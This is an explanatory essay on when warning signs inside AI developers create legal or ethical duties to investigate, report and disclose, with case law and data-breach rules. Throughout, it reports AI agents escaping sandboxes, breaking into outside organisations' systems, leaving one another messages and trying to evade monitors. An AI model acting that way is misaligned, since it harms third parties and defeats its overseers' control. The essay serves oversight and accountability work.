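# When warning signs inside an AI company trigger duties to investigate and disclose

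## Warning signs inside an AI company, and the duties they can trigger

Companies that build artificial intelligence systems come across flags, which are signals that something may be wrong. A flag can be an odd test result, an alert from monitoring software, or a report from an employee, a user or an outsider. Most flags come to nothing, but a few are the first sign of an event that hurts somebody, and the company often sees that sign before anyone else does.

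Rules have long required carmakers and drug companies to follow up on reports of defects and side effects. Such rules are new for AI. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models, to report certain serious events to the authorities. Most warning signs fall outside the classes of events that these laws define.

### Where flags come from

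An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has publicly committed to running evaluations for warning signs at set intervals. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the maker of ChatGPT meets its legal obligations. Under the framework, staff run a set of tests before deployment and compare the scores with levels they chose beforehand. OpenAI treats one round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better tools or prompting may later reveal more. High scores are also inconclusive, so human testers and outside experts investigate further.

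Models also misbehave outside formal tests, during training or when the company's own staff use them. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Monitoring software reads transcripts, which log what the model wrote and did in each attempt, and flags suspicious ones. OpenAI extended this monitoring after its models escaped a test and compromised another company's systems, an episode it recounts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), monitors covered most settings inside and outside the company, including every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had widened its monitoring to most internal use of agents, which are models that carry out tasks over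 many steps. Monitors can raise alerts quickly. When an OpenAI model reached the live internet from an isolated environment in September, they flagged it within 15 minutes, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

Monitoring customers produces flags about people as well as models. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, but this figure is a poor measure of danger because Anthropic can ban an account for any breach of its terms, including use from a region it does not serve. A specialist team looks for more serious misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the team disrupted over roughly eight months, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. The company shared what it learned with authorities and industry partners when it thought this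 appropriate.

Employees can notice warning signs that software is not set up to detect. At OpenAI, any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what its developers or users intended. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, for the news site Axios, that employees who think the company should disclose a case can go to senior leadership if the reviewers overrule them. Complaints about the company itself go through whistleblowing channels. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and in December 2025 Anthropic was about to publish one. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* identified as a weakness that OpenAI's channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to answer the complaint on the company's behalf.

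The remaining warning signs come from outside the company, when customers file support tickets, regulators or journalists contact it, or researchers come across traces a model has left. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had made them public, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

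### How many flags there are

Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Models had bypassed guardrails, escaped sandboxes (sealed-off testing environments), hijacked websites, set up message boards and tried to get around monitors. Some of this happened in internal tests and some in the real world. Mills relied on unnamed sources, who knew of no real-world harm from most of the episodes and said the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands.

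The count is so high largely because developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. In one set of adversarial experiments, where the model could not solve the task without escaping its sandbox, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

Mills calls all of these episodes incidents, but the total includes failed attempts and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Mother Jones repeated the figure and stressed that the companies facilitate such behaviour for safety testing. The total is better read as a count of flagged episodes, an unknown number of which were real incidents.

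Anthropic's own records show the proportion more exactly. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described how Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. After finding a fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about one in fifty, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

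Four in 9.2 million is a tiny yield, but the published result leaves out less severe cases, and the second-stage reviewer came from the same family of models as those under review. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, has sought a fuller count. In a letter of 2 September to Anthropic's chief executive, it objected that the company had not addressed a question about how many times in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits.

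### Flags, incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities

Suppose a company is developing a model to run the front desk of a hotel chain. During a test that should run offline, monitoring software marks a transcript in which the model typed the web address of a real hotel. At this point the company has a flag, and nobody knows whether the request reached the hotel's server. If engineers find in the network logs that it did, and that the model copied guests' passport scans, the company has a confirmed incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused harm or exceeded its permissions.

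Now suppose a released version of the model, which has permission to set door codes, gives every room the same code, and a clerk notices before any guest arrives. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Finally, suppose testers ask the model to break into mock-ups of ten hotel booking systems, and it breaks into all ten without human help. The testers have found a dangerous capability, even though no hotel has lost anything and the model did what they asked.

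These categories can overlap. A model that leaves its sandbox and happens to damage nothing has caused an incident, because it exceeded its permissions, and probably a near miss as well. A flag is a fact about what the company has noticed, whereas an incident, a near miss or a dangerous capability is a fact about the world or the model. A flag may turn out to point to any of these, or to a faulty test.

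People disagree about how much of this developers should report. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers share information on all three with governments, one another and independent experts. They noted that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, was limited to tangible harms and did not track near misses. They argued that reporting helps people learn from failures, which can expose weak safeguards even when no one is hurt. It also helps governments prepare, because their security experts can ask for further tests if they hear early that a model has new cyber or biological abilities. Kolt and colleagues acknowledged that safety information can also be sensitive information about how a model works, so they would restrict some of it to governments and require recipients to be able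 to protect it.

Other schemes set different thresholds. In September 2025 OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research published findings on deceptive behaviour in advanced models. A news monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, covered them in the entry *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025). It classed an article about the findings as "Complementary Information", neither an incident nor a hazard, because the research concerned a recognised risk and no harm had occurred. The label was automated and not an official OECD view. Kolt and colleagues would have wanted the findings reported, since their list of dangerous capabilities includes evidence that a model can deceive. OpenAI later moved somewhat closer to their position. Under the disclosure framework it adopted in September 2026, an incident need not cause harm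 or form part of a wider pattern to qualify, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

Evidence of a dangerous capability can matter even when it is incomplete. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. OpenAI sorts abilities into tiers, and a model reaches one of its thresholds if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it, even though it had no direct evidence of this.

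### Five duties with five triggers

A flag can give rise to five duties:

- Investigate. The company finds out what lies behind the flag. This duty generally needs the least evidence, because its purpose is to get more.
- Report to an authority. The company tells a regulator or another public body. The law usually names the class of event and sets a deadline.
- Warn those affected. The company tells the people or organisations whose data, systems or safety are at stake, so that they can protect themselves.
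- Inform investors or the public. Investors have a claim to facts that would weigh in a reasonable investment decision. What a company must tell everyone else about an incident depends heavily on what it has promised.
- Stop or fix. The company halts a test, a training run or a release, or repairs the fault and carries on.

Each duty has its own trigger, so a flag can require a company to investigate without requiring anything else. In the hotel test, if the logs show that the model's request never left the sandbox, the company has no one to warn and probably nothing it must report to a regulator, though it was still right to look. If the logs show copied passports, the hotel and its guests need to know, and a data protection authority may too. The break-in at the mock-up hotels might justify holding back the release, but it has no victims to warn.

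A company can also halt work before it finishes investigating. Anthropic, for example, resumed most of its reinforcement learning after a pause but kept some high-risk environments shut until people could review them by hand. OpenAI's written procedure separates several of the decisions. Staff first assess whether an event counts as an AI safety incident and how severe it is, and investigators then establish its cause, scope and impact. Whether any law requires an outside report is a further question, with its own criteria. Thousands of investigations may therefore lead to very few reports without any breach of the rules, and outsiders can infer little from the low number of reports about how many flags there were.

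### Law, promises and ethics

Duties also come from different sources. Some are legal, and a regulator or court can enforce them. Others come from commitments that a company has published about its own conduct. Others are ethical, in that critics or the company's own staff believe it owes something to the people its systems put at risk, regardless of what law or company policy requires.

One episode in 2026 involved all three. That spring, OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki. Reuters reported in early September that company officials had known about the hijacking and chosen not to disclose it. According to CNA, OpenAI replied that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

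Fortune (2026) found that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, but that the EU's AI Act, which obliges providers to report serious safety issues, might have. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when. OpenAI may not have been required to file it, since companies can also report out of caution.

OpenAI published its commitment afterwards, on 16 September, when it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour. According to Fried and Sabin, reviewers place each case on one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which often involve third parties, take longer, and security or legal obligations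 can delay the release of details.

Some critics consider a promise of this kind too weak. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure is limited and that lawmakers should expand current laws so that the public learns of the next incident, whichever company it comes from. The ethical argument for such demands is that the developer holds the information while other people bear part of the risk. Even so, a company should not necessarily publish everything at once, because it may also owe a third party confidentiality, or time to fix a vulnerability before attackers read about it.

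The sources can also overlap. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a company policy, to meet the requirements of California's law, and keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for practices that may go further than the law. Ethical demands can also become promises, and promises can become law. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was disclosing voluntarily because the industry had no common framework with explicit standards, and that it hoped its approach would inform shared standards and regulations.

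## When a company is taken to know about a problem

Most of the duties that a flag can trigger depend on what the company knows. A developer cannot warn a hotel about a break-in that nobody has noticed, and a deadline for telling a regulator has to start at some point. But a company learns things only through its people, records and software, and each may hold a different piece of information about the same event. A company could postpone its duties by not informing senior managers if the law counted only proven facts that had reached them. Counting every line in every log would put companies in breach over facts that nobody could realistically have found. Legislators and courts have settled on several standards between these extremes.

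### Four states of knowledge

Suppose the developer's hotel front-desk model, which should have run offline during a test, reached a real hotel's server overnight and copied guests' passport scans, and a network log recorded the transfer. If an engineer opens the log in the morning and sees the files, the company has actual knowledge, because someone there knows. If she sees only an alert that the model typed the hotel's web address, she can't tell whether the request got through, but she has enough information that a reasonable person would open the log. This is inquiry notice. If she then forgets about the alert, the law may still treat the company as knowing about the passport scans, because reasonable care would have revealed them. This is constructive knowledge. Wilful blindness involves a deliberate act, as when her manager thinks the request very probably succeeded and deletes the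 log so that nobody can confirm it.

Section 18 of California's Civil Code, as printed in Justia's *2010 California Code*, distinguishes actual notice, meaning express information of a fact, from constructive notice, which the law imputes. Under section 19, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, anyone who has actual notice of circumstances that would lead a prudent person to inquire has constructive notice of whatever the inquiry might have shown. The forgotten alert would therefore give the developer constructive notice of the passport scans, because the log would have shown them. Section 19 would be harder to apply if the system had never kept a log, because the engineer might have inquired and found nothing. The section is a general rule and sets no time limit for the inquiry.

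The leading American authority on wilful blindness in civil cases is the US Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), a patent dispute over deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied a fryer that the French company SEB had patented in the United States. The model it copied was bought in Hong Kong and had no US patent markings. Pentalpha hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that the design was a copy, and he did not find SEB's patent. SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew it was encouraging American retailers to infringe a patent, but it had no direct evidence of this.

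The Court allowed wilful blindness to stand in for knowledge if the defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court found that Pentalpha met both conditions, largely because the justices could see no reason for keeping the lawyer uninformed except to plead ignorance later. The Court distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness, where a person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, where a person should have known of the risk but did not. Under these definitions, the engineer who forgets the alert is negligent. A manager who knows there is a serious risk and leaves the log unread because the team is busy may be reckless, but only the manager who deletes it is wilfully blind.

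Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that a person can think a fact highly probable, still conclude that it is not so, and therefore not know it. In his view, judges should not widen a law that requires knowledge by adding a state of mind that seems equally blameworthy. An AI developer could raise the same objection if a regulator relied on wilful blindness under a law that mentions only knowledge. The doctrine has a long history in criminal law, and *Global-Tech* extended it to one kind of patent claim, so it is uncertain whether it applies to reporting duties.

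### The discovery rule and Merck v. Reynolds

Courts have most closely examined the difference between suspecting and knowing in cases about limitation periods, the time within which a person must sue. The period normally starts when the person has a complete claim. This is unfair to victims of fraud, because the deception can keep them from discovering the fraud until the period has ended. Under the discovery rule, the period instead starts when the victim discovers it or would have discovered it with reasonable diligence.

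In *Merck & Co. v. Reynolds* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to investors who accused the drug company Merck of misrepresenting the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx. By statute, they had to sue within two years of "discovery of the facts constituting the violation" and within five years of the violation itself. They sued on 6 November 2003. Merck argued that this was too late because they had known enough, or should have, before 6 November 2001.

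The investors had seen warning signs by then. In March 2000 Merck announced the results of a study called VIGOR, which compared Vioxx with another painkiller, naproxen. About 4 in 1,000 people on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 1 in 1,000 on naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart and that Vioxx did no harm, which became known as the naproxen hypothesis. Merck admitted that nobody had observed this benefit before.

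More signs followed in 2001. Patients sued in May, and in August an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* called for a trial to assess the heart risk. In September the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, released a warning letter calling Merck's marketing misleading. Merck's shares fell by 6.6 percent over several days and had recovered by 1 October.

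A trial court thought that these events had put the investors on inquiry notice no later than 9 October 2001. It started the clock on that date and dismissed the case. An appeals court reversed, and the Supreme Court agreed that the investors were in time. Its reasoning had several steps:

1. "Discovery" covers facts that the plaintiff actually found and facts that a reasonably diligent plaintiff would have found, whichever comes first.
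2. The facts that count include the defendant's state of mind, because securities fraud requires an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. A false statement is often no proof of this. A company that wrongly predicts its earnings may have lied or may simply have made a mistake.
3. Inquiry notice is the point at which a diligent person would begin to investigate. Discovery comes when the investigation would have produced the facts, which may be days or years later. The clock starts at discovery.

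As a fallback, Merck argued that the two-year limitations period should start at inquiry notice for plaintiffs who did not investigate. The Court rejected this too, because the statute makes no exception for them. These plaintiffs gain nothing by failing to investigate, since the two years still run from the date when a diligent person would have had the facts.

The Court concluded that Merck had not shown that a diligent investor would have found evidence of fraud by November 2001. The FDA had described the naproxen hypothesis as a possible explanation, though it faulted Merck for giving too little weight to the alternative, that Vioxx caused clots. The patients' lawsuits alleged only in general terms that Merck had concealed risks, and included nothing specific to suggest that it knew the hypothesis was false. More telling evidence came out in November 2004, when *The Wall Street Journal*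 reported an early email in which Merck's head of research had said that the cardiovascular events in VIGOR were "clearly there". The justices did not decide which later event amounted to discovery, because any date after 6 November 2001 was enough for the investors to win.

This rule governs people who sue and sets no deadline for a company that finds a problem in its own product, but two parts of the reasoning carry over to a developer reading its own data. First, a warning sign, the investigation it calls for and the resulting discovery can fall on different dates, so an alert about the hotel's web address does not amount to discovery of the stolen passports. Second, the date of discovery can be hypothetical, so a developer that never opens the log could not rely on its own failure to look.

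Unlike an investor in 2001, who had no way to read Merck's emails, a developer can open its own logs within minutes. The time a court might allow an outsider, sometimes years, would therefore be hard to justify for the developer. The developer may also have an incentive to delay, since waiting can put off an unwelcome report, whereas a plaintiff who waits risks losing the claim.

California's frontier AI law requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of its "discovery", and *Merck* gives some support for reading that word to include what a diligent developer would have found. But the justices relied on more than a century of courts reading "discovery" this way in limitation law, and a developer could answer that a reporting law has no such history. The Court also contrasted the securities statute with another federal law in which Congress had written "actual knowledge",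 which shows that legislators can choose the narrower standard when they want it.

### When a company is "aware" under EU data-breach law

European data protection law comes closer to a developer's situation, because the organisation that must report also holds the records. Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The controller must notify a regulator of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming "aware" of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

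The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, defined awareness in *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). A controller is aware when it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data, a standard between suspicion and proof. For example, a company that loses a USB stick holding the only copy of unencrypted customer data becomes aware when it realises the stick is gone, because it has lost access to the data. This is so even if it never learns whether a stranger read the files.

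Many alerts are less clear than a missing USB stick. The Board allows a short period of investigation after the first alert, during which the controller may not count as aware. In one of its examples, a customer reports an email from someone impersonating the company, containing accurate details of the customer's use of the service. The company investigates and finds an intruder in its network and signs of access to personal data. At that point it becomes aware and the 72 hours begin. The company uses that time to assess the risk to individuals, and a fuller investigation can continue afterwards.

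The Board left companies little room to use the grace period to investigate slowly. The controller must act on any initial alert and should normally complete the preliminary work soon after it. If the controller does not act in time and a breach turns out to have occurred, regulators can treat the delay as a failure to notify. Companies must also have measures to detect breaches, and the Board mentions software that correlates log data to produce alerts. Whether a company counts as aware under the GDPR therefore depends partly on how well it has equipped itself to detect breaches.

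In the hotel example, the unopened log would not immediately make anyone aware of a data breach, but the alert would require someone to check promptly. Once the engineer saw the passport files, there would be little doubt that a breach had occurred. If the developer then sent the hotel evidence of the copying, the hotel would become aware as well. The Board gives a similar example, in which a third party receives a customer's data by mistake and shows the controller evidence of this. The GDPR does not extend this standard to AI incidents that involve no personal data, but the standard is a workable model for them.

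### Whose knowledge counts

A company knows things only through the people who work for it, so the law needs rules for when their knowledge counts as the company's. American agency law generally treats a company as knowing what an employee knows if the fact matters to that employee's job. A company would therefore normally be taken to know about an intrusion that its security analyst knew about, but not one that a cook had only overheard a rumour about. An exception can apply when the employee is acting against the company, for example by hiding their own theft from it.

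Large companies often divide work between subsidiaries and contractors, and this can delay the moment when the responsible person hears of a problem. Twitter found this out when a bug made some users' private accounts public. The company responsible for European users was Twitter International Company, based in Ireland, and the American company Twitter Inc. processed data for it. Ireland's regulator set out what happened in the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry Concerning Twitter International Company* (2020):

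| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2018 | An outside contractor that screened bug reports for Twitter received a report of the fault |
| 29 December | The contractor sent its assessment to Twitter Inc. |
| 2 January 2019 | Twitter Inc. began its security review |
| 3 January | Twitter Inc. judged the fault a potential data breach |
| 4 January | Staff opened an incident ticket but left the data protection officer off it |
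| 7 January | The Irish company learned of the breach |
| 8 January | The Irish company notified the regulator |

The Irish company argued that it had reported within a day of finding out. The Commission decided that it ought to have been aware by 3 January at the latest, which put the 72-hour deadline two days before the notification. The law firm Goodwin Procter called this "constructive awareness" in a commentary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The Commission reasoned that the duty to notify would lose much of its effect if a controller could wait until its processor told it about a breach. It also rejected Twitter's explanation that the winter holidays had delayed the start of the review, because the service kept running over the holidays and users remained at risk. It imposed a fine of $500,000.

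The ruling is stricter than the Board's guidelines in one respect, because on 3 January Twitter Inc. had identified only a potential breach, which is arguably short of reasonable certainty. The Commission did not need to say exactly when awareness began, because the notification was late even counting from the latest date it would accept. It did not choose 26 December, when the contractor first had the report, so the decision leaves room for some screening before the notification period starts.

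Twitter broke a second rule by keeping poor records. Its main document on the breach did not explain the delay or how the company had assessed the risk to users, and the Commission had to ask repeatedly for clarification. To defend the date it became aware of a problem, an AI developer would need a record of who saw each alert, what they concluded and when they passed it on.

### How a flag travels upward

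OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Staff assess a potential incident, then notify the relevant internal teams. Response teams contain it and may write a retrospective. The plan's definitions are designed for running the response, so they cover more events than the law requires OpenAI to report. A separate plan handles some cybersecurity incidents. An event such as a model breaking into a hotel's server might fall under both plans, and staff would have to make sure that neither team assumed the other was handling the reporting.

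The framework commits OpenAI to meeting legal deadlines but sets no time limits for the internal steps. It also describes drawing information for the report from "the investigation and remediation phase". Investigating before reporting is sensible if the deadline runs from when investigators reach a conclusion. But if a regulator later decided that OpenAI should have known earlier, as the Irish regulator decided about Twitter, a careful investigation could already have used up much of the time available.

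Employees can also raise concerns themselves. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), in its current form since 12 January, requires managers to escalate issues promptly and lets staff go to the Compliance team or use a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. The policy sets out different processes for two types of concern.

Misconduct means a breach of law or company policy, or a workplace health and safety risk. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days. An investigator then gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether a violation occurred. The person who made the report should normally receive an update within 30 days.

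Under OpenAI's policy, an AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The company prefers staff to raise these concerns through ordinary discussion, but they can also take them to Compliance. Compliance reviews the concern with experts to see whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are, or take the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. The policy states that this process is "not considered a formal investigation".

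The distinction makes sense for disagreements about judgment, such as whether a safeguard is strong enough, but less so for reports of fact. Suppose a tester reports that the hotel model seems to have copied real passports. This fits the definition of an AI safety concern, but the company needs to find out whether it happened. The company could do that under its incident plan, provided Compliance sends the report there. Either way, a court would have good reason to say that the company knew about the allegation from the day the tester made it, whatever the company called its review.

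### Protection for staff who report

Employees who fear for their jobs may not use internal reporting channels. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, bars frontier developers from punishing a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules. This protection, in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code (reproduced by FindLaw), applies to reports made to certain people, including the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the information, which is well short of proof.

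Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. Each quarter, they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. This makes it hard for a board to claim ignorance of a concern for long. But quarterly sharing is much too slow to be the main way officers and directors learn of an incident that the company must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

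The definitions, also on FindLaw, limit the protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and a catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argued that it is unclear which employees are covered, and that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently fall outside the rule. Other employees are protected when they report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, including a company's failure to report a critical safety incident.

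The law's largest omission is contractors, according to the same analysis, because AI companies often rely on them for red-teaming and safety evaluations. The people who see a warning sign first may therefore be unprotected. The Institute also noted that an employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest hunch and then loses anonymity may have no claim under section 1107.1. The labour commissioner's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, although an employee can also sue for damages.

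OpenAI's own policy is broader in some ways. It forbids retaliation against employees, contractors and other outside workers, and it covers safety concerns with no threshold of 50 people. It also confirms that staff may go to an outside authority without telling the company first. But these are promises by the employer, and a contractor in California may find them harder to enforce than a statutory right.

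### An alert that only the on-call engineer has seen

A model that OpenAI was training reached the live internet on 20 September 2026, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer saw the alert. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) gave the times from OpenAI's technical report. The model received its first reply from outside at 9:50. Monitoring software raised its highest alert 12 minutes later, and a reviewer saw it at 10:05. An automatic brake should have ended the run but failed, which caused confusion about whether to stop it. Staff shut the run down by hand at 12:34.

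Reading alerts was the reviewer's job, so what the reviewer learned at 10:05 would ordinarily count as OpenAI's knowledge. The company could not plausibly have argued that it knew nothing until a senior manager heard. It is harder to decide how much the reviewer learned. An alert that a model may have reached the internet gives the company inquiry notice. It has actual knowledge of an escape once someone confirms that it happened, which might take minutes with the records at hand.

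The two and a half hours would be a small part of a 15-day reporting period but a more noticeable part of a 24-hour one. The delay matters more for containment, because the run continued throughout. If the reviewer had gone off shift without telling anyone, the Twitter decision suggests that a regulator would have counted the lost days against the company. OpenAI would have been in a weaker position than Twitter, which could at least point to two separate legal entities.

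### A log that nobody has read

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed the company's slow disclosures partly on the need to understand "petabytes of agent activity logs", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. Storing logs does not give a company actual knowledge of lines that no person has read. Whether it has constructive knowledge of them depends on what reasonable care would have involved.

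Before anything has been flagged, reasonable care may well require a company to use software to scan for obvious signs of trouble, especially if its product is good at reading text, but it cannot require staff to read everything. Anthropic's search of its transcripts is evidence that a developer can do such scanning on a very large scale, though one company's extraordinary review does not by itself establish what every company should do routinely.

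Once a flag points to particular logs, a company mostly loses the excuse that it had too many to read. The agents behind the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, had been leaving one another messages since May, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. OpenAI published this in August. After the attack, any diligent investigator would have read those agents' records, so under a rule like section 19 OpenAI would have had notice of what they contained. Whether it should have found the messages in May or June is much less certain, and would depend on what its monitors covered at the time and what similar companies were doing.

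Leaving the logs unread would not usually amount to wilful blindness. *Global-Tech* requires that the company believe a problem is highly probable and take a deliberate step to avoid learning of it. A developer that switched off a monitor because it kept finding break-ins would come much closer to meeting that test.

### A flag that an AI reviewer has dismissed

Suppose monitoring software flags the hotel transcript and a second model reviews it. The second model classifies the web address as part of a mock-up and closes the case, and no human sees it. Anthropic used this arrangement in its transcript search, which flagged far more than staff could have read in a reasonable time.

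If a human analyst had made the same mistake, the company would have known that the model had typed a real hotel's address, but would have misjudged what this meant. With an AI reviewer, it is doubtful that anyone knew anything, because the law attributes people's knowledge to a company but has no settled rule for attributing a model's output. On this view, a developer that automated all its reviews could have less actual knowledge than one that employed people to do them. Constructive knowledge is the obvious remedy, since it depends on what reasonable care would have revealed, not on who was looking.

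Whether the company is taken to know about the problem would then depend largely on whether it was reasonable to trust the reviewer. A developer would have a good case if it had measured how often the reviewer missed real incidents, checked a sample of closed cases by hand and sent the most serious alerts straight to people. Its case would be poor if it had never tested the reviewer, or if the reviewer tended to miss the same problems as the model it was checking. For personal data, the EDPB's guidelines similarly accept automated analysis of logs but recommend directing information about all security-related events to a responsible person or persons.

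The nearest precedent is Twitter's contractor, which screened reports on Twitter's behalf. The Commission did not count the screening time toward Twitter's deadline. The precedent is limited, though, because the contractor passed the report on, so the Commission never had to decide what would have followed if the contractor had wrongly dismissed it. An AI reviewer also leaves a written explanation for each decision, which a hurried human often does not. If that explanation mentioned that the hotel's address looked real, a regulator could later use it to show what a reasonable person would have noticed.

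## When a warning sign must be investigated

No general rule of American law requires a company to investigate every warning sign, but several bodies of law developed for other purposes can require an investigation. Courts hold companies liable for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, and reasonable care often includes looking into a warning. Product safety regulators give manufacturers a fixed number of days to investigate a complaint. In Delaware, shareholders can sue directors who ignore red flags. A company that expects a lawsuit must also preserve the evidence.

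Nobody wrote these rules with AI in mind, but each can be applied to the detailed record OpenAI has published of the weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Weighing care against probability and harm

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone else. The best-known way of measuring reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the size *L* of the loss if it does, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

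*B* < *P* × *L*

The precaution would have cost less than the loss it could be expected to prevent. The attendant had been away for 21 hours without a good excuse, so the owner had to bear part of the loss.

Investigating a flag is also a precaution. In the case of the hotel model, suppose an engineer needs half a day, costing $500, to trace the request in the network log. If one in 1,000 such alerts is a real break-in, and a break-in costs the hotel and its guests $2 million, the expected loss per alert is $2,000, so the engineer should investigate. Strictly, only the loss she could still prevent should count. If the passport scans have already been taken and a prompt warning would prevent 40 percent of the damage, investigating is worth $800, which is still more than it costs.

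By the same arithmetic, a developer doesn't have to pay people to read every flagged transcript. Anthropic searched its transcripts, flagged 9.2 million and found four serious incidents. If each incident had caused $5 million of damage, reviewing a flagged transcript would have been worth at most about $2.17. Having people read them at $10 each would have cost $92 million to prevent $20 million of harm. Automated review at five cents each would have cost $460,000, and a developer that declined to pay for it would be hard to defend.

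Repeated flags strengthen the case for investigating because they raise *P*. If a second alert about the hotel model raises the chance of a real break-in from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the expected loss rises from $2,000 to $40,000, enough to justify paying several engineers for a week. But the person assessing the second alert will see this only if she knows about the first.

All these dollar figures are invented, and a developer would struggle to produce real ones for an event that has never happened. Courts rarely do the calculation. They generally ask what a reasonable person would have done, and the formula explains what makes a precaution reasonable. Liability for negligence also arises only after someone is hurt, so a company that repeatedly ignores warning signs owes no compensation if nobody is harmed.

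Following industry practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for losses in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios that would have picked up the weather forecast, even though few owners supplied them. If an AI developer showed that its competitors reviewed alerts the same way, a court would give this some weight but could still find the whole industry careless.

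### A product rule with deadlines

Companies that make, import or sell consumer products in the United States have a more exact duty. They must inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately when they have information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. In Part 1115 of its regulations, CPSC (2019) explained how it counts the time:

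1. A firm has information once an employee who can appreciate its significance receives it.
2. The information should normally take no more than five days to reach the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting.
3. If the information is not clearly reportable, the firm may investigate, normally for no more than ten days. When the ten days end, the Commission treats the firm as having everything that a diligent investigation would have found, even if it never carried one out.
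4. The firm must report within 24 hours of having information that reasonably supports the conclusion. If that happens on the third day of the investigation, the firm can't wait for the tenth.

CPSC's current guidance for businesses limits an investigation to ten working days, excluding weekends and holidays. The agency expects a firm that takes longer to show why the extra time was reasonable.

The third step removes most of the advantage of not looking. It follows the same reasoning as *Merck*, but specifies a number of days instead of leaving open what diligence requires.

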